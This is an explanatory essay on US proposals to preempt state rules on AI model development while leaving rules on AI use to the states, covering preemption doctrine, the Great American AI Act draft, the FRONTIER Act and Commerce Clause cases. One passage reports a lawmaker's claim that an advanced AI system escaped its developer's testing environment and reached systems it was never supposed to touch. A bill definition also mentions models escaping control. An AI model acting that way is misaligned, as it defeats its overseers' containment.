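# Preempting state rules on AI model development while leaving AI uses to the states

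## How AI models reach users, and how federal law displaces state law

Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all write rules for artificial intelligence, but federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. The more recent proposals would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models but still let them regulate how people and businesses use them. The fullest version is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Judging this division requires knowing who does what between the start of training and the finished product, and what happens in court when Congress sets state law aside.

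### From training to product

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Suppose that, following the usual steps, one company trains a language model and a second company builds a hiring tool on top of it.

The first company is the model developer. Before training starts, its staff decide how large the model will be, what it should be good at and which text, code and images to collect. Next, in pretraining, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably. At this point, nobody has chosen the hiring tool or any other product. The model is general-purpose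 because it can serve many tasks that its developer did not pick in advance. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. Laws usually define them by the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Next the developer fine-tunes the model, training the same weights further on smaller and more selective material. People write sample conversations, raters compare answers, and the software makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Much of a model's manner, including its tendency to refuse certain requests, comes from this stage, as does a growing share of its ability. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, about an international survey of the science, describes a shift of effort towards refining models after their initial training.

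The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, then test the model for errors and dangerous abilities. If the results are bad, the developer may return to fine-tuning. Managers then decide whether to release the model. Everything up to and including that decision counts as development. Deployment starts when the developer makes the model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software.

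How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send text and receive answers over the internet, it can log requests, block some of them, replace the model with a new version, or cut a customer off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

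The hiring-software company in the example pays for access to a model on the developer's servers. Its engineers write standing instructions ("score each applicant against the job description"), connect the model to a database of applications, add a filter that removes names and build a screen that shows recruiters the scores. None of this changes the model's weights. The result is an AI system, a product or service built around one or more models. The same model may be part of thousands of other systems unrelated to hiring. If the company substantially changed the weights, say by fine-tuning the model on its clients' past hiring decisions, it would become a model developer as well.

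An employer then buys the tool. The software company that offers the system and the employer that uses it are both deployers, called "operators" in some state laws. The employer decides whether a person reviews the scores. The software company controls the instructions and the filter, and the original developer controls the weights.

Suppose an employer's hiring tool marks down older applicants. The cause might lie in the pretraining text, the raters' preferences, the software company's instructions or the employer's own criteria, and a fix at one stage may make up for a fault at another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers also combining safety measures across stages, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure matters less. A single aim, such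 as keeping a chatbot from helping with a crime, can therefore involve work on both sides of any line between developing a model and using it.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When federal law displaces state law under this clause, lawyers call it preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes cases where Congress explicitly said it was displacing state law from cases where it left courts to infer that.

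In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts read the wording closely, so small differences can affect the result. One railroad safety statute lets states regulate until there is a federal rule "covering the subject matter". In a case about a collision at a crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits blocked a claim that the train had gone too fast. It allowed a claim about poor warning devices at the same crossing because the federal rules did not cover that subject fully enough. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject usually reaches further. The Court has also read state "requirements" to include common-law duties, the judge-made rules behind most negligence suits, but it read "a law or regulation" in a boating statute to mean only rules made by legislatures and agencies. In an AI statute, the choice between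 such terms could decide whether an injured person can still sue a developer.

Under field preemption, courts infer from the extent of federal regulation that Congress left no room for the states, so even a state law that doesn't conflict with federal law must give way. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that courts have barred states from regulating the construction and operation of nuclear plants, and from passing laws out of concern about radiation, but have left many other state laws on the plants in place (Bullock (2025), *AI Federalism*). Courts rarely find field preemption, as the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), when it let Kansas prosecute people who had put other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms to get jobs.

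Conflict preemption requires some federal law, though less than field preemption does. It applies when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Without a federal statute on building AI models, state laws have little to conflict with and there is no occupied field, so the proposals in Congress rely on express preemption clauses.

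Most such bills also contain a savings clause, a list of state laws that the statute leaves alone. The list often includes generally applicable law, such as fraud or negligence law, which applies to AI as it does to everything else. A savings clause helps the states, but a court can still find that federal law displaces a claim the clause appears to protect. The federal car safety statute says that meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that sentence to hold that the statute's express preemption clause did not reach a suit over a car's safety. The Court still rejected the suit because the claim conflicted with the aims of the federal scheme.

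States also cannot count on winning the doubtful cases. The Supreme Court has long said that it presumes Congress does not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety, but the Congressional Research Service lists many decisions in which the Court ignored that presumption. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that suggestion.

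The power to displace state law starts with Congress, and a president does not acquire it by signing an executive order. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas refused because its procedural rules barred a second appeal. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supplied it here. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, the Court likewise said that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

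Federal agencies are in a stronger position, because Congress can authorise them to issue regulations that displace state law. The privacy group EPIC's claim that no agency can do this, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), is therefore a little too broad. For AI, the difficulty is finding a statute that gives an agency this power. In a commentary on a leaked draft of the 2025 executive order, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) found nothing that clearly gives the Federal Communications Commission, one of the agencies in the plan, authority over AI development.

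### The attempts of 2025

The first serious attempt at preemption was far broader than the current proposals. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported, and the bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Under the clause quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, no state or local government could enforce a law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the clause covered both models and systems, it would have applied equally to rules about training and rules about finished products. The exceptions did not make that distinction either. One spared laws with criminal penalties, and another spared generally applicable laws.

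Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the moratorium's consequences in a *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Her list includes a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, which concerns development. It also includes bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and several cities, civil claims over sexual deepfakes, and state rules on AI in political advertising, all of which concern use. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had reason to read it broadly, and she marked some entries as uncertain, but the main examples follow from the moratorium's text. By her reading, the moratorium also did the opposite of today's proposals in one respect, because states could still have enforced rules on AI that their own agencies developed, but not rules on how those agencies bought and used commercial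 AI.

In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants so that it could stay in a budget bill. Sources disagreed about how much money a state would have put at risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version affected only a new $500 million fund. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that one revision probably affected the whole $42.5 billion programme. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, but she abandoned it, saying that Congress should pass its own protections on children's safety and privacy before blocking those of the states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

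The vote count makes the idea look more unpopular than it was. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to loose drafting and the workarounds that budget rules required, and warns that many of the 99 senators had no objection to a ban as such. Bullock's *AI Federalism* gives more weight to the substance of the moratorium, which would have removed nearly all state rules specific to AI without putting a federal rule in their place.

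Supporters tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, confirmed that Republican leaders were circulating language to revive the ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump backed the effort and called for one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes. A week after Scalise spoke, the leaders had not published any text, and public accounts of the plan did not distinguish between developing AI and using it. Congress left the language out, and McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) presents this as the reason the administration turned to executive action.

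On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order instructs federal officials and, in keeping with the limits on presidential power, cancels no state law. The Attorney General was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of their broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs". Bullock, writing about a draft of the order, thought the funding threat had the most potential to change what states do, chiefly in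 smaller and poorer states that cannot easily forgo the grants.

The order doesn't distinguish between building and using AI either. It refers to burdens on "developers or deployers" together, and its main example of a bad state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, binds both. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on the state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions are defined by topic, so they cover a state rule on child safety whether it governs the training of a model or the design of an app. They restrict only the draft bill, so the task force remained free to sue over a child safety law.

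In *AI Federalism*, published during the fight over the defence bill, Bullock had already argued for a narrower approach, in which Congress would displace only the kinds of state law that it replaces with federal policy. On this view, if Congress adopted safety rules for frontier models, it could reasonably preempt state laws on the same subject, but it would have no good reason to preempt state laws on self-driving cars in the same bill. The White House published its own framework for legislation on 20 March 2026 (*The Politics of AI Regulation*, National Law Review, 2026), and the House draft that confines preemption to AI development followed in June.

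## How the bills word the line

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before a bill is introduced. Four colleagues, two from each party, joined them. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most of the draft's 269 pages deal with other matters, such as cybersecurity, research and data on the job market. Section 121 and a few definitions set the line between building AI and using it. In July the same six members introduced a shorter bill with a different clause on state law, so there are now two House versions of the line.

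### The ban on regulating development

Section 121 would displace any state or local law "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The ban would cover a start-up's model for reading X-rays as well as a frontier model, although the draft's main duties for developers apply only to frontier models. For most models, states would lose the power to write rules on development, and no comparable federal rules would replace them.

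The word "specifically" narrows the ban. A general privacy act may limit the data that an AI developer can collect, but it limits everyone else too, so it does not specifically regulate the building of models. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is hard to predict how far the word narrows the ban. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office paraphrases the phrase as "specifically targeting", which sounds more like a test of the legislature's aim than of what its law governs, but a court would start from the statute's word, "regulating".

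"Development" has a definition of its own. It means the acts "performed or directed by a developer" with respect to a model before its deployment. Because of the word "directed", it includes work that a developer hands to others, such as the raters who compare answers or an outside firm that tests for dangerous abilities. The definition then gives examples:

- setting the objectives of training or fine-tuning
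- training or fine-tuning the model, or otherwise substantially changing its weights
- evaluating the model before deployment and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release

Collecting training data is missing from the examples. The list opens with "including", however, so the general words probably cover it anyway.

*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a developer as anyone who designs, trains or substantially modifies a model. That would include the hiring-software company from the earlier example if it substantially fine-tuned its model, and section 121 would then stop a state from writing rules specifically for the fine-tuning.

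The definition of development stops at deployment, so its reach depends on when a model counts as deployed. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. Neither does a company's own use of its model, since no third party receives it. If "deployment" has the same meaning in section 121, a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff never deploys it, and states could not write rules specifically for that model however long the company used it. The June draft is less clear, because the official summary refers to "internal and external deployment decisions", which suggests that in-house use may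 also count as deployment.

### What states would keep, and what Washington would add

The official summary lists three kinds of state law that section 121 leaves in place: laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws regulating the use or deployment of AI. DLA Piper expects many state AI laws to survive on this basis, including those on companion bots and commercial chatbots.

Because the draft preserves common-law remedies, a person injured by a model could sue its developer for negligently leaving certain material in the training data, even though a state legislature could not order developers to remove that material. A different section would make federally licensed auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, so an injured person could sue the developer but generally not the auditor that had approved its safety plan.

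Bullock calls the exemption for "post-deployment activities" somewhat opaque, and it could lead to disputes. Suppose a state requires a developer to maintain a web page, for as long as its model is on sale, describing how it tested the model before release. The developer maintains the page after deployment, but everything on it concerns development. The developer would say the state was regulating its testing, and the state would say it was regulating a product on the market.

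The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Preemption ordinarily makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so states could go back to enforcing their existing laws when the ban ended. The ban's stated purpose is to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks", but the main federal duties in sections 111 and 112 would also expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, the country would return to roughly its current arrangement. Even with the time limit, the ban was politically difficult for a Democrat, and Roll Call (2026) reported that the idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback.

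In return, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan is adequate. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the federal government of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sue to enforce some of these duties, even where states could no longer write the rules.

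### Three invented state laws

The clauses are easier to judge when applied to particular laws. Suppose that a state passes three.

Its testing law requires every developer to test AI models before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to file the results with a state agency. Section 121 would clearly bar this law because it regulates AI models by name, binds developers, and governs evaluation before deployment, which is one of the examples in the definition. Insurance Journal also reads the draft as ruling out state laws that require testing before a model's release.

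Its review law requires any employer that scores job applicants with AI to tell them so and to have a person look at each rejection. Section 121 would leave this law in place because the employer is a deployer, the duty begins long after the model's release, and nobody has to change how a model is built.

Only its purchasing law is in doubt. That law lets an employer use an AI hiring tool only if the developer of the underlying model tested the model for age bias before release and published the results. This looks like a rule about use, since it binds employers and the state can fine only employers. But only the developer can meet the condition, because the test must take place before the model's release, and the definition counts that testing as development. A court would probably uphold the law if it looked at what the law names and whom it binds, but might well strike it down if it looked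 at what the law makes people do. Judges have used both approaches with other federal statutes.

The legislature could remove most of the doubt by redrafting the requirement so that employers had to commission a bias test of the finished hiring tool, as they had set it up. The duty would then fall on a deployer and concern a system in use. The test would cover the software company's instructions and filters as well as the model. That may be a better test for hiring, because it measures the scores that applicants receive. The same redrafting would not work for the testing law, which is meant to find a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company can use it.

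### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, but it treats state law very differently. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, and one sponsor, Scott Peters, credits comments from researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill.

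Section 9 of the bill prohibits states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas, which are disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of incidents to governments. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the clause matches preemption to the functions the bill itself takes on, and names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

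The line between building AI and using it now appears in the exceptions. States may regulate the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers and users, provided that they impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". This wording states the line more plainly than anything quoted from section 121, but it has less legal effect because it only limits an exception. A state law that imposes such obligations loses the exception's protection, but section 9 preempts it only if it also falls within one of the three subject areas.

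The difference shows when the invented laws are set against both House texts and against the 2025 moratorium.

| Invented state law | 2025 moratorium | Section 121 of the June draft | Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law: developers test models for weapons risks before release and file the results | Barred | Barred | Filing barred, testing apparently allowed |
| Review law: employers disclose AI scoring and review rejections | Barred | Saved | Saved |
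| Purchasing law: employers use only models that developers tested for age bias | Barred | Doubtful | Probably allowed |

The moratorium, which covered both models and systems, would have blocked all three laws, and its exceptions would not have exempted them. Section 121 would have preserved at least the review law.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt the part of the testing law that requires developers to file results with a state agency, because that filing is a disclosure about catastrophic risk. Section 9 does not expressly bar the duty to run the test, which is not a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. A developer could still argue that the duty is preempted, because the bill tells federal officials to set minimum requirements for safety plans, and a court might find that a state's own testing rule obstructed that scheme. The purchasing law should be safer, because age bias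 in hiring is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines one.

The narrower clause also has drafting problems. One is that the bill does not define "new". If the word refers to obligations that states create after the federal act takes effect, the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive, even though they are the clause's stated targets. "New" might instead mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, a reading that fits the official summary better.

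The subject area on incident reporting is also a problem. The bill ties the other two areas to catastrophic risk, but this one covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". Those words could cover a state rule that made the developer of a scan-reading model report missed tumours. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that drafting issues could extend the preemption to state laws on safety problems that affect patients and consumers, and this passage seems the most likely to do so. A court might still confine it to frontier models, given its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", and the rest of the section. The bill does exempt state laws on harms to minors from the use of AI systems, without the proviso about developers, so a state could probably still make a developer report cases in which its chatbot encouraged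 a child to self-harm.

The definition of a model adds to the uncertainty. The bill defines "artificial intelligence model" the way a 2020 federal statute defines "artificial intelligence," as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both a hiring tool and the model inside it fit that description. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, excluding those who are solely deployers. Read literally, these definitions could make the hiring-software company a developer even if it never changed the model's weights. Misclassifying the company would affect states little where the ban concerns catastrophic risk, but it could matter for incident reports.

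Section 9 also lacks the June draft's explicit protection for common-law remedies. It applies to any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and "requirement" could cover negligence suits, as it has in other statutes. Most such suits should survive under the exception for generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. A claim that a developer negligently failed to disclose a catastrophic risk would be the most likely to be preempted, because it clearly falls within one of the three areas.

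The preemption is permanent, unlike the three-year ban in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that it would take effect at once, while the federal audit market would take years to build. The bill's timetable supports part of this complaint. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, and the largest would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own rules on the same subjects. But the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the June summary does not list.

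### The Senate talks and the bills' progress

The sponsors released the June draft for comment and did not intend it to pass as written. The clause they put into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) omits the draft's general ban on state development laws. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced. As of early September, LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action.

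By then attention had moved to the Senate, where Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were in talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that the negotiators disagreed about how far the legislation should go, although theirs was still the bill most likely to lead to action that year.

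Some of the draft's contents then appeared in the press. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. That description could fit a clause as broad as the 2025 moratorium or one as narrow as section 9, and the difference would decide whether the invented review law and purchasing law survived. Only statutory text could settle which was meant, and the senators had introduced none by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. It was then unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

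Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

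## The case for giving Washington the models and states the uses

Supporters of the split want Congress to regulate how AI models are built and the states to regulate how people use them. They include Obernolte and Trahan, several think-tank analysts, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups and so stands to gain from lighter rules on building models. Their reasons vary in strength, and some justify a much narrower law than section 121.

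### How a slogan became a division of powers

In an early version of the idea, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) urged federal and state lawmakers alike to focus on harmful uses of AI rather than on how companies build it. Perault, who heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that no single law governs how engineers build computers, yet a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. Lawmakers likewise put no burdens on the internet's basic protocols, and they punish people who attack others with hammers without dictating how to make a hammer. In his view, rules on building models would burden start-ups most and would not change whether someone who uses AI to commit fraud is liable.

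The history is selective. The federal safety standards in *Geier* govern how manufacturers build cars, because a badly designed car can injure people even when its driver did nothing wrong. AI models can also cause trouble before anyone misuses them. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch, according to the press release from Rep. Obernolte's office. Punishing people who misuse finished products would do little about an incident like that.

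By September 2025, the slogan had become a constitutional argument. In a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The firm's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says more explicitly that Congress should take the lead in regulating model development because models inevitably cross state lines. The Daily Upside covered the firm's proposals in *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*, a week after Trump's December executive order.

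The shift matters because the original slogan gave no reason for Congress to regulate development either. Even in the later version, the firm wants a light federal rule. Developers of the more powerful base models would disclose basic facts such as who built the model, when it came out, what it is for and which languages it supports. The roadmap also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, but it has no equivalent of the June draft's licensed auditors. A sceptic could fairly suspect that the firm cares more about displacing state rules than about what replaces them. But Obernolte and Trahan make the same argument about interstate trade, and they would put much heavier duties on the largest developers.

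### One training run, fifty states

Obernolte made that argument well before the draft. In February 2025 he called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue" and said that fifty sets of state rules would create an enormous barrier to entry, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). He and Trahan made the argument again in the op-ed that accompanied the June draft, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50."

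The reasoning depends on the cost of training. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (2026), and the developer then offers the same weights everywhere. If one state ordered developers to leave certain chemistry papers out of their training data, no developer would pay for a second training run just for that state. It would either follow the rule when training its only model or try to stay out of the state. If it complied, people in the other forty-nine states would get a model shaped by a legislature they had no part in electing. If the state instead required employers to have a person review rejected job applicants, employers in other states could ignore the rule.

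Perault and Ramaswamy applied this reasoning to New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that was then awaiting the governor's signature. The bill covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A developer in Washington State could do all its training there and have no customers in New York, yet still be liable because another company had built a New York service on its model. If the developer had published the weights, even a licence prohibiting use in New York would not reliably prevent this.

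The argument is strongest against state rules that change the model, like the hypothetical rule on chemistry papers, and weaker against disclosure rules. Publishing a safety plan to satisfy New York puts some burden on the developer, but it doesn't change the model in Ohio, and people in Ohio can read the plan too. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require documents and reports of this kind.

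Supporters reply that even paperwork requirements add up when many states impose them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends both the June draft's preemption and the narrower version in the FRONTIER Act. He argues that a national framework works best where state laws would duplicate or, worse, contradict one another, which could force companies to build separate products for different states. Contradictory laws would be a serious problem, but King does not name two state laws that a developer cannot obey at once. Duplication is a more ordinary burden that companies in many industries already deal with.

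### What the pork case decided

Some supporters go further and argue that the Constitution already bars states from regulating much of model development. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that principles the founders built into the Constitution settle who has authority over AI, and that muddled rulings on interstate commerce had made the question seem open. Perault and Ramaswamy rely on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law.

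The hardest case for this argument is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if farmers kept the breeding pigs in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch or turn around freely. California imports almost all its pork, so farms elsewhere would bear most of the cost of compliance. In effect, California voters changed how farmers in other states house their pigs, much as a state rule on AI training might change how a developer elsewhere builds a model.

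The pork producers conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as everyone else. They first argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. The Court rejected that rule, noting that nearly all state laws have effects outside the state. In the older cases the producers cited, states had protected their own businesses from outside competitors. After *Ross*, a state AI law that treats all developers alike does not fail simply because most of them are outside the state.

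The producers' second argument relied on the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. It also failed, but the justices disagreed about why. Four of them thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Justice Barrett thought they had plausibly claimed one, but concluded that a court cannot weigh the price of pork against a moral objection to cruelty. Chief Justice Roberts and three others also thought the burden was substantial.

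Five of the nine justices accepted that the burden might be substantial, but the producers still lost. Perault and Ramaswamy could have made more of this, but they say a majority found the burden insufficient. They also overstate Roberts's position when they say his group would have struck down Proposition 12. According to the Federalist Society, Roberts would have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim.

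Perault and Ramaswamy's main argument about AI is that developers have fewer options for dealing with a state's rule than pig farmers do. A farmer could follow California's rule everywhere, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there, and could pass at least some of the cost on to customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep them out of a state. A safety test covers the whole model, so a developer cannot run it for one state only. And many people use AI products for free, so developers have no price to raise for them.

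These differences are real, but they don't help every developer equally. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse customers in a state and forbid its business customers to serve people there. A developer can also follow the strictest rule everywhere, which many farmers did not want to do. Perault and Ramaswamy admit that a court might treat offering free products as a company's preferred way of doing business, which the doctrine does not protect. Their argument works best for developers of open-weight models. Roberts worried that California's law would affect pork producers who sold nothing there, and an open-weight developer with no New York customers is in much the same position.

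The wording of a state law would also matter. Proposition 12 regulates sales inside California. A state could copy that approach by banning anyone from offering a frontier model within its borders unless the developer had tested it for weapons risks. A law that regulated training in other states with no link to a local sale or use would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states. They also criticise AB 1018, a California bill from the same year, because it was not limited to models developed or deployed in California.

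On the whole, *Ross* makes it harder to defeat state AI laws without an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as a general narrowing of the doctrine. Judges could also reject a challenge to a state testing rule for Barrett's reason, if they found it as hard to weigh compliance costs against a lower risk of catastrophe as to weigh pork prices against cruelty.

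The decision leaves Congress free to override state laws that the Court declined to strike down. Justice Gorsuch noted that pork producers had pressed Congress for a law, but that it "has yet to adopt any statute that might displace Proposition 12". He and two colleagues added that choices between goods that can't be measured on one scale belong to the people and their elected representatives. Congress could therefore decide that one state's training rules burden the rest of the country too much, without having to prove that the burden was "clearly excessive". It could also leave those rules in place.

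*Ross* does not specifically support separating models from uses, however. Congress can regulate interstate trade in hiring tools and chatbots as well as in models, and a state rule about a chatbot sold nationwide can also affect people in other states. Supporters therefore need reasons beyond the interstate argument to explain why Congress should take over the rules for models but not for uses.

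### Few developers, many builders

One such reason, according to Chilson, is that few companies train frontier models. He estimates that developers release dozens of significant new frontier models a year, while companies and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, and probably millions. A federal rule on models would therefore bind a small group of companies and leave the states in charge of a far larger field. For this reason, Chilson calls the preemption in section 121 "extremely narrow". Bullock calls it "sweeping", though the two also disagree about how to read "model" in the draft.

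The small number of frontier developers supports the FRONTIER Act better than it supports section 121. Representative Scott Franklin said that the July bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Its most demanding duty, an assessment by a licensed outside organisation, applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Section 121 is not limited to frontier models, and having few frontier developers is no reason to displace state rules on all the other models.

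Chilson's point is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen Horowitz's concern for start-ups. If training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a state law that covers only frontier models will directly burden few small companies. The concern is stronger where a state law also covers cheaper models, because a company without a legal department would then have to meet the same requirements as its largest competitors.

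Chilson argues more broadly that Congress should lead because AI policy has national and international consequences. He says some opponents of preemption seem content to let states in effect set federal policy. He also worries about the White House, which he says has blocked releases of frontier models in opaque and unpredictable ways. He thinks this has made members of both parties more interested in a deal on how to govern model development.

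The FRONTIER Act would address that worry. The U.S. House text makes the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give written reasons, a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. Developers would value this protection, and it is a good argument for a federal statute but a weak one for preemption, because Congress could limit the president's powers without preempting state law.

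### National dangers and local harms

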